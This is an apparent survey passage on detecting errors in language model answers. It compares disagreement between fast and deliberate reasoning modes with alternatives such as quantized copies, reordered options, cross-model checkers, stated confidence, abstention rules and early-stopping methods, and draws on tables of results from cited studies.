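When nobody can say which answer is right, disagreement between the modes can't be checked against correctness. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each model answered each scenario three times per mode and named the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties). The table compares the most common answer in each mode.

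| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts per scenario differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its frameworks differed on 4 to 22. The amount of reasoning also varied 80-fold, so the table can't show which model's judgments are most sensitive to reasoning.

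In all five models the framework changed more often than the verdict, so a comparison of verdicts alone would miss many of the changes.

A changed verdict shows that the judgment is unstable, but not which mode's answer is wrong. Agreement among different models doesn't show this either. On the 21 scenarios where the models' fast verdicts were split, an average of 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models agreed with reasoning, up from 5.4 without it. Madur notes that this increase wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With reasoning, the models also disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios where their fast verdicts had been unanimous. The models may also agree on classic dilemmas because they learned the standard answers from the same philosophy texts.

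Without an answer key, consistency is easier to test than correctness. Madur wrote ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a personal detail such as nationality, race or religion, which usually shouldn't affect the verdict. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied within three of the ten sets in fast mode and one in deliberate mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each varied within two sets in fast mode and one in deliberate mode, and the other two models each varied within one set in both modes. Ten sets are too few to establish that reasoning makes verdicts more consistent.

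## Would another wording, copy or model give a better second opinion?

A useful second opinion matches the first answer when that answer is right and differs when it is wrong. Its source must be competent enough to reach right answers and independent enough not to repeat wrong ones. Switching between fast and deliberate modes is one way to get a second answer. The alternatives range from asking a slightly altered copy of the same model to asking a model from another company.

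### The same model at lower precision

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes some answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested whether these changes reveal errors. An 8-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model and a copy with 3 to 6 bits per weight answered the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions, using the same prompts. Both copies picked an option letter immediately, so the experiment compares two fast answers.

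The baseline is the entropy of the 8-bit copy's option probabilities, which requires no second reading. The alternatives use the probability of the first answer in a second reading, either by the 6-bit copy or by the 8-bit copy with every option moved one place. The table gives AUROC on 4,199 questions that Khan and T did not use to choose between scores.

| Signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Extra cost, in 8-bit passes |
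|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer | 0.682 | 0.767 | 0 |
| Probability from the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 | 0.76 |
| Probability with reordered options | 0.732 | 0.809 | 1 |
| Whether reordering changed the answer | 0.657 | 0.705 | 1 |
| Confidence measures plus the 6-bit copy | 0.691 | 0.770 | 0.76 |
| Confidence measures plus reordered options | 0.742 | 0.815 | 1 |

The 6-bit copy added almost nothing because it mostly repeated the first copy's confidence. For the 0.6B model, the 6-bit copy's score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, compared with 0.47 for the score from reordering the options.

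A yes-or-no comparison with such a close copy can't detect errors well. The 6-bit copy changed only 15.8% of the 0.6B model's answers, although about half of the model's answers were wrong. Even if the copy had changed only wrong answers, the AUROC would have been just 0.66. Rougher copies disagree more often, but mainly because they are worse models. The 3-bit copy was close to guessing and differed most from the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was confident, so one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as 4-bit rounding, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on quantization itself.

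### Reordered options and reworded questions

Reordering the options helped detect errors even where the model was confident. On the third of the questions with the lowest entropy, the 0.6B model was wrong 29.5% of the time. Reordering identified those errors with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy. One likely reason is that some of the model's confidence came from the order of the options, which Khan and T describe as a known weakness of language models on multiple-choice questions.

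The yes-or-no version of the reordering signal did worse than entropy in both models. Recording only whether the fast and deliberate answers match may have the same weakness, because it discards the information in the probabilities. But entropy is a much weaker baseline after long reasoning, when the answer's tokens nearly always look certain, so disagreement between the two modes may outperform it more easily there.

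Reordering works only when a question has answer options, but other questions can be reworded. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared paraphrasing a prompt with repeating it unchanged. It also tested adding an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, for example a sentence about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The table gives average AUROC across 16 models.

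| Question set | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrased prompts | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

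Paraphrasing did worse than plain repetition on all six sets, perhaps because a paraphrase can change the question's meaning. Adding the sentence did best on all six. Its score uses 60 answers per question, 30 with the sentence and 30 without, so a little of its lead may come from the extra samples. This method is also the most similar to a graded mode-disagreement signal, because both compare two distributions of answers from the same weights.

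Writing the answer in another formal language can make matching errors rarer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. When two wrong specifications were in the same language, they had the same meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When they were in different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

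### Different instructions for each voter

Nitarach tried to make votes more independent by prompting a model to use different strategies across its attempts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each of 50 olympiad-level problems from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3) eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. The original prompt asked for step-by-step work with planning and checking. The other prompts told the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

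The last column of the table averages each prompt's score when used alone, weighted by how many of the eight attempts used that prompt. This column is not in the paper.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved | Average of the prompts' separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original only (mean of 21 runs) | 39.3 | |
| Small cases only | 37 | |
| Work backwards only | 39 | |
| Classify only | 36 | |
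| Five original, one of each other | 40 | 38.6 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 | 38.2 |
| Two of each | 38 | 37.8 |

The mixtures solved 0.2 to 1.8 more problems than the averages of their parts. Each was a single run, and repeated runs of the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the gains may be due to chance. But we would also expect small gains if different strategies made errors slightly less alike and their lower accuracy cancelled most of the benefit.

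Nitarach also argues that random sampling already makes the attempts diverse enough. The correlations offered as evidence follow automatically from the formula, as explained earlier. More useful evidence comes from a test in which sampling was less random. Varied prompts should have helped most there, but the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt solved 38. These were also single runs.

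A weak fast answer would cause the same problem if it were counted as a vote. If it is used only as a warning, it can't outvote a correct deliberate answer, but it can still cause false alarms.

### Several numerical estimates from one model

Numerical estimates allow a closer parallel with the human inner crowd. Chuang and colleagues took 30 separate estimates from each of ten older models, on questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. Llama 3.1 70B's single most likely answer missed by 655% of the true value on average, but the median of its samples missed by only 49%. GPT-4's error fell only from 104% to 100%. Much of Llama's gain probably comes from the median discounting wild guesses, since the mean of its samples missed by 312%. However, the researchers found no consistent link between the gain and the spread or skew of the samples.

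A median or mean can't remove an error that all the samples share. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) collected 30 estimates per task from each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared them with a mixed group of ten estimates from each model. One task was to estimate Amazon's average share price in 2024 from earlier prices, without the company's name. Claude's estimates missed by an average of $41.63, and their mean missed by the same amount, which happens only when all the estimates fall on the same side of the truth. The mixed group's mean missed by $27.70.

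The mixed group's mean had the smallest error on three of the eight tasks and the largest on only one, where every group's error was below 1%. Claude alone was best on two tasks and Gemini alone on three. Mixing models therefore did more to protect against choosing a bad model for a task than to improve on the best one.

Asking for several estimates in one reply is less reliable, because the earlier estimates are in the model's context when it generates the later ones. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates of probabilities that follow from a base rate and a test's accuracy. Compared with asking for one number, this raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 percentage point but slightly lowered the error of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

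A follow-up separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for a weight with each estimate raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. The request itself had changed the estimates, since using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

### A second model as the checker

A second model can check an answer without writing one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the checker the question x and the first model's answer y, then measure how improbable the checker finds each of the answer's T tokens. They call the result cross-model perplexity:

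CMP = exp(−(1/T) ∑ ln pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where pᵥ is the checker's probability. For a one-token answer, CMP is 2 if the checker gives it a probability of 50% and 100 if it gives it 1%. When Llama-3-8B wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability. Cross-model entropy uses the same pass but measures how uncertain the checker is at each position, whatever the first model wrote.

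The table compares these scores with two methods that use more compute. Each figure is an average over the model pairs in which the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first model.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
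| Semantic entropy of ten samples from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Whether the checker's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Whether cross-model perplexity works better than one model's own confidence depends on the task. Across all pairs, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.727 on MMLU, while the first model's token entropy averaged 0.595. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's entropy scored higher, at 0.779 compared with 0.750.

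Simply comparing the two models' answers is the method most like mode disagreement, and it beat semantic entropy on three of the four tests. Its AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K can't fairly be compared with the 0.77 to 0.80 found earlier for fast and deliberate answers from one model, because the checker was often far more accurate than the model it checked. For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of GSM8K problems, and the smallest Llama model only 37%. Wrong answers to these problems rarely match, so the AUROC depends mostly on the share of the checked model's right answers that the checker reproduces. Anyone with such a strong checker would do better to use its answers directly.

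Gorbett and Jana did not test any pair in which the checker was less accurate than the model it checked. The checker is usually less accurate when a fast mode checks a deliberate one, or when an outside model checks the best model available.

When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. The two models' accuracy differed by only one point. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. On TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity generally worked better the more accurate the checker was relative to the first model, with a correlation of 0.63. On MMLU the correlation was only 0.12, and models of similar size from different families could check each other well.

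### Are models from different families independent?

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim. This rate equals the product of the two models' error rates plus the covariance of their errors, as it does for two modes of one model.

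One study tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using probes that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was higher for those pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

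Making two models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them less correlated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Other studies also found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Sharing a developer raised that likelihood by only about two percentage points, from a baseline of 60%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote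 of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Independence may matter more when a system can learn how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined probability forecasts from 15 models on 94 yes/no questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A logistic regression fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

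The size of a model's weight in this regression correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy rank (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine models got negative weights, which Bates and Granger's formula also allows when errors are highly correlated. But the best combination was barely better than answering 50% every time.

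### Discussion among copies and among different models

Models can also exchange reasons before settling on an answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room and told them to seek agreement. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar, the group's agreed answer had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same three models' initial estimates.

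Discussion produced no detectable gain in groups of three copies of one model, whichever model the researchers used. The result was the same when the models judged submissions to a machine-learning conference. Discussion probably adds little because the copies start with the same knowledge and tend to give the same reasons.

Even so, the best single model often beat the mixed group. Google's model, answering alone several times, was more accurate than the mixed groups at estimating disks and forecasting World Cup football results. Anthropic's model was more accurate than the mixed groups at judging submissions, where Google's was the weakest of the three. A mixed group is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model suits the task.

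These results don't show whether a second round of reasoning over a fast and a deliberate answer would help, because the copies all used the same method to produce their first answers, while the fast and deliberate modes can use different ones.

### Cost, access and the missing comparisons

The options also differ in what they require. The table covers a user who already has a deliberate answer.

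| Second opinion | What the user needs | Extra computation | Direct comparison with mode disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | A model with a mode switch | One short answer | |
| Second deliberate answer | Any model that reasons | One long answer | Yes, on mathematics |
| Lower-precision copy | Downloadable weights | One slightly cheaper run | None found |
| Reordered options | Multiple-choice questions | One more run | None found |
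| Added neutral sentence | Nothing special | Many more answers | None found |
| Another model's answer | Access to a second model | One answer | None found |
| Another model's score | Its probabilities for a given text | One pass over the answer | None found |

Only the earlier experiment with a 7B model compared second opinions directly, and it found that a fast answer and a second deliberate answer gave about equally good warnings on GSM8K and MATH500. Any other ranking has to be inferred from studies that used different models, questions and baselines. A lower-precision copy looks like the weakest choice, since it shares the first model's method and nearly all its weights. A different model of similar skill seems more likely to expose a falsehood stored in the first model's weights, but the high collision rates between model families make this uncertain.

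Some of the missing comparisons would need no new model runs. Althoubi scored twelve signals of error, including agreement, entropy and the length of the reasoning, but not disagreement between modes. The study's records include both modes of two Qwen3 models, so researchers could use them to compare mode disagreement with all twelve.

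## How should a disagreement signal be built, tested and used?

Suppose a developer runs a question-answering service on a hybrid model, shows users the deliberate answer, and generates a fast answer only as a check. The developer has to find out how often the deliberate answer is wrong when the two differ and whether a check that uses less compute would work as well, then decide what the service should do in those cases.

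### Building the signal

The developer needs a set of questions with known answers, similar to the questions users ask. The developer then runs both modes on each question in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. The length of each reply shows whether the mode switch worked.

The next step is to extract the final answers and check whether they mean the same thing, not whether they are true. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, repetitions of one hallucination belong in a single group because the model is being consistent.

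A matching rule can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, with most mistakes involving wordy refusals. If a rule splits a share s of true matches and merges a share m of true mismatches at random, the distance between the signal's AUROC and 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − s − m. In the earlier invented test of 100 questions, splitting 6% of the matches would lower the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.69.

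Systematic mistakes do more damage. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and checked every apparent error by hand. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one came from a disputed question. For example, the software had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. It used the same rule to compare a model's answers with each other, which risks the bias described earlier for an over-strict judge.

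The developer then counts how often the deliberate answer is right when the two answers agree and when they disagree. In the invented test it was right in 89% of agreements and 57% of disagreements. The developer uses these shares as the probabilities that new deliberate answers are right. But 100 questions are too few to estimate them precisely. The 95% confidence intervals are 80% to 94% for agreements and 39% to 73% for disagreements. Measuring accuracy in disagreements to within five points would require about 380 disagreements, or roughly 1,350 questions.

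The probabilities also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose users start asking harder ones and the deliberate mode's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but the two modes still agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The AUROC stays at 0.70, but an agreed answer is right only 67% of the time, and a disputed one 25%. The developer should label a fresh sample whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

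### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a false date, so the check has to work claim by claim. The fast and deliberate answers will rarely mention all the same facts, and a claim missing from the fast answer isn't contradicted by it. One solution is to turn each claim in the deliberate answer into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "In what year did she move to Paris?", and put it to the fast mode in a new conversation.

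Automatic comparison of claims needs checking too. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the claims with Wikipedia. Sonnet labelled 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but the researchers upheld only five of those labels.

### A fair test

A fast answer is worth generating only if the same computation couldn't produce a better warning of error some other way. In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3-8B averaged 7,066 tokens per deliberate answer and 1,674 per fast one. At those lengths, the alternatives require the following amounts of computation.

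| Method | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Two fast answers | 3,348 |
| One deliberate answer with stated confidence | slightly over 7,066 |
| Five fast answers | 8,370 |
| One deliberate and one fast answer | 8,740 |
| One deliberate and four fast answers | 13,762 |
| Two deliberate answers | 14,132 |

The test should therefore compare a mixed pair with five fast answers, and two deliberate answers with one deliberate answer plus four fast ones. Methods that use only fast answers check a different answer from the one the other methods check, so the test should compare the error rate and coverage of the answers the user finally receives.

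*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) provides a useful design. It counts every token a method generates, including critiques and checks. It also draws 16 answers per question once, then subsamples them to measure the accuracy of repeated sampling at many budgets without new runs. All comparisons use the same questions, but with 150 of them, the standard error of a difference in accuracy was still 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Detecting a difference of about one point, like the one found earlier between mixed and deliberate pairs, would take thousands of questions.

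A report of such a test should give the collision rate and the shares of questions that both modes, only one mode or neither answered correctly. It should also include the full risk-coverage curve, because a single score can mislead. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 versus 0.21), but stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve (average risk of 0.30 versus 0.44). Both differences were within wide margins of error.

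Several other explanations for a good or bad result need controls:

- **Option order.** Shuffling the options separately for each run, and comparing the content of the chosen options, removes agreement that comes from a shared bias against certain letters.
- **Lucky guesses.** On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC should appear beside the guessing ceiling derived earlier.
- **Length.** The test should fit one formula that predicts errors from the deliberate answer's length alone and another that adds disagreement, then compare them on new questions.
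- **Unequal accuracy.** If the fast mode is right on a share q of the questions that the deliberate mode gets right, the AUROC can't exceed ½ + q/2. Reporting q shows whether a poor result comes from a weak fast mode or from shared errors.

### Adding stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes almost no extra compute and is a strong alternative to measuring disagreement. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this stated confidence with answer agreement in three open reasoning models. The table gives average AUROC.

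| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two answers | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement between two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Average of confidence and agreement, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |

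Agreement between two deliberate answers was a worse signal than the confidence stated in one answer, but combining the two signals worked better than using the confidence stated in eight answers. A likely reason is that two answers either match or don't, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. Disagreement between a fast and a deliberate answer is also all-or-nothing, so it might gain as much from being combined with stated confidence, and a fast answer would take far less compute than a second deliberate one. A fair test should include this combination.

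In September 2026, however, Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar average, which combined stated confidence with agreement among three extra samples. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but neither change was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the larger experiment, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, and stated confidence alone left little room for improvement. Agreement still had its usual weakness of missing errors that the model repeats, since all three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's.

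Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, 4–9% of the confidence scores for the same answers crossed an 80% threshold. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can change which confidence signal looks better. The prompt and the scoring rule should therefore be fixed before the test.

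### What to do when the modes disagree

If the service shows the deliberate answer whenever the modes disagree, users see exactly what they would have seen without the fast answer, and the warning goes unused. Whether the service should withhold the answer instead depends on how harmful errors would be.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a rule for this. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses C. Answering with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, so it beats refusing when

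p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

With C = 0, this matches Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors by t/(1 − t) and tell models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t. For example, a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3.

The next table applies that penalty to the invented test. It assumes that a refusal loses no points, that a human reviewer is right 95% of the time, and that sending a question to the reviewer deducts half a point.

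| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the deliberate answer | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Withhold it when the modes disagree | 64 | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| Ask a person when the modes disagree | 90.6 | 9.4 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Ask a person every time | 95 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

Withholding disputed answers doubles the score here, but showing them would be better if the penalty for an error were below 1.33 points or the penalty for a refusal were above 0.71. If the penalty for an error were above 8 points, it would be better to withhold the agreed answers too.

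Refusals deserve particular attention because reasoning makes models less willing to refuse. Half of the 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench* call for a refusal, for example because they rest on contradictory premises. Turning on reasoning made all four models tested decline fewer of these. For MiMo V2.5 the share fell from 82% to 58%, so on at least 24% of them the fast mode declined and the deliberate mode answered. But reasoning also raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74%. A fast refusal followed by a deliberate answer should therefore have its own category and its own measured accuracy. (*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found only a slight drop in refusals on medical questions.)

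For factual questions, searching for evidence is often the better response to a disagreement, and the two answers show what to search for. If one answer is that Australia administers Christmas Island and the other is that the United Kingdom does, a reliable source can show which is right. Kalai and colleagues caution that a model may still guess when a search finds nothing conclusive, and that search may not fix miscalculations. Running the calculation as code is a better check for those.

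Having the model think again is the least certain option. Mirzaei tested small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of mathematics problems and found that rewriting an answer after self-criticism worked less well than using the same number of tokens on fresh attempts. With the 7B model, the two rewriting methods scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below repeated sampling. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct, so a method that retried only after finding a mistake never retried. Mode disagreement can trigger a retry without relying on the model's own assessment, and JointThinking's gains suggest that larger reasoning models can use a second round better.

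When the fast and deliberate answers disagree, a human reviewer should see both, preferably without knowing which mode produced each, because long reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Rules for deciding when to reason

Other systems use a warning to decide whether to reason. In the confidence-gated system described earlier, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used 10% of the questions to set the threshold, aiming to lose at most one point of accuracy, and tested it on the rest. The table gives each model's results with its best confidence score. The first four columns of results follow from the published accuracies of the fast mode, the deliberate mode and an ideal system that reasons only when the fast answer is wrong.

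| Model | Both right | Only deliberate right | Only fast right | Both wrong | Questions sent to reasoning | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 16.2% | 91% | 0.7 |

The ideal system would reason on only 46%, 32% and 42% of the questions, so using the confidence scores achieved part of the possible saving. The shares also show that the fast mode was wrong on 75–78% of the questions that the deliberate mode got wrong, across seven question sets including common sense, law-school admission tests and mathematics.

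Choosing a mode before seeing a proper answer is harder still. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three of the R1 models described earlier. Asking a model whether it needed to reason worked badly. One such method chose to reason every time, and another cut the 7B model's accuracy on GPQA from 47.5% to 29.3%. Methods that used the model's token probabilities or internal activity usually kept accuracy close to that of reasoning every time, but often saved few tokens. The researchers picked the best thresholds after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse. Skipping the reasoning doesn't always save tokens either, since the 32B model's "no thinking" answers to MATH500 were slightly longer than its reasoned ones.

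*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of switching rule on mathematics, science and programming. A prompt can let the model choose how much to reason, a router can classify the question first, or the model can start with a fast answer and switch to reasoning if its tokens have high entropy. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training. The average accuracies are recalculated from the five published scores because the paper's own averages are about ten points too low.

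| Rule | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 50.9% | 16,400 |
| Never reason | 52.4% | 5,500 |
| Model chooses | 57.6% | 12,400 |
| Router chooses | 54.0% | 14,300 |
| Start fast, switch if uncertain | 55.8% | 21,200 |

No rule was best for every model and subject. Letting the model choose beat constant reasoning in four of six models, but it lost 3.5 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 5.2 with Seed-OSS-36B. Starting fast was best for programming with Qwen3.5-9B but reduced accuracy on mathematics. A rule tuned on one model or subject therefore needs new tests before use on another.

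### Stopping when the answer stops changing

A developer can also try to save tokens by interrupting the reasoning at intervals, forcing an answer each time, and stopping once several forced answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, call this self-consensus and show that it is unsafe when used alone. They tested 3,520 stopping rules by replaying them on recorded, complete chains of reasoning on mathematics problems. No rule met any of the three standards they had set in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one point of accuracy for a saving of at least 10% of tokens, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points for 30%.

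Early agreement often came before the model had worked out the problem. On one MATH500 problem, a 7B model answered 37 in ten consecutive checks before reaching the correct answer, 46. Across all of MATH500, the first answer given in three consecutive checks was right 50.5% of the time, while the answer after the full reasoning was right 90.7% of the time. In the first tenth of the reasoning, rewording the request for an answer changed the answer 54% of the time.

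Requiring longer agreement before stopping helped only by reducing the token savings. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of tokens, but about one in nine stops kept an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake and only 16 preserved a right answer that it would have lost.

These forced answers are far from independent, because each draws on the same reasoning as those before it. Agreement among separate runs is a better reason to stop sampling, as in Ding's simulation.

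Mo and colleagues also tested DEER, a method that stops the reasoning when the model gives a high probability to a trial answer at a natural break. DEER met all three standards, and under the strictest it used 28% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points. Stopping early can work on mathematics, but the decision to stop needs more evidence than an unchanged answer.
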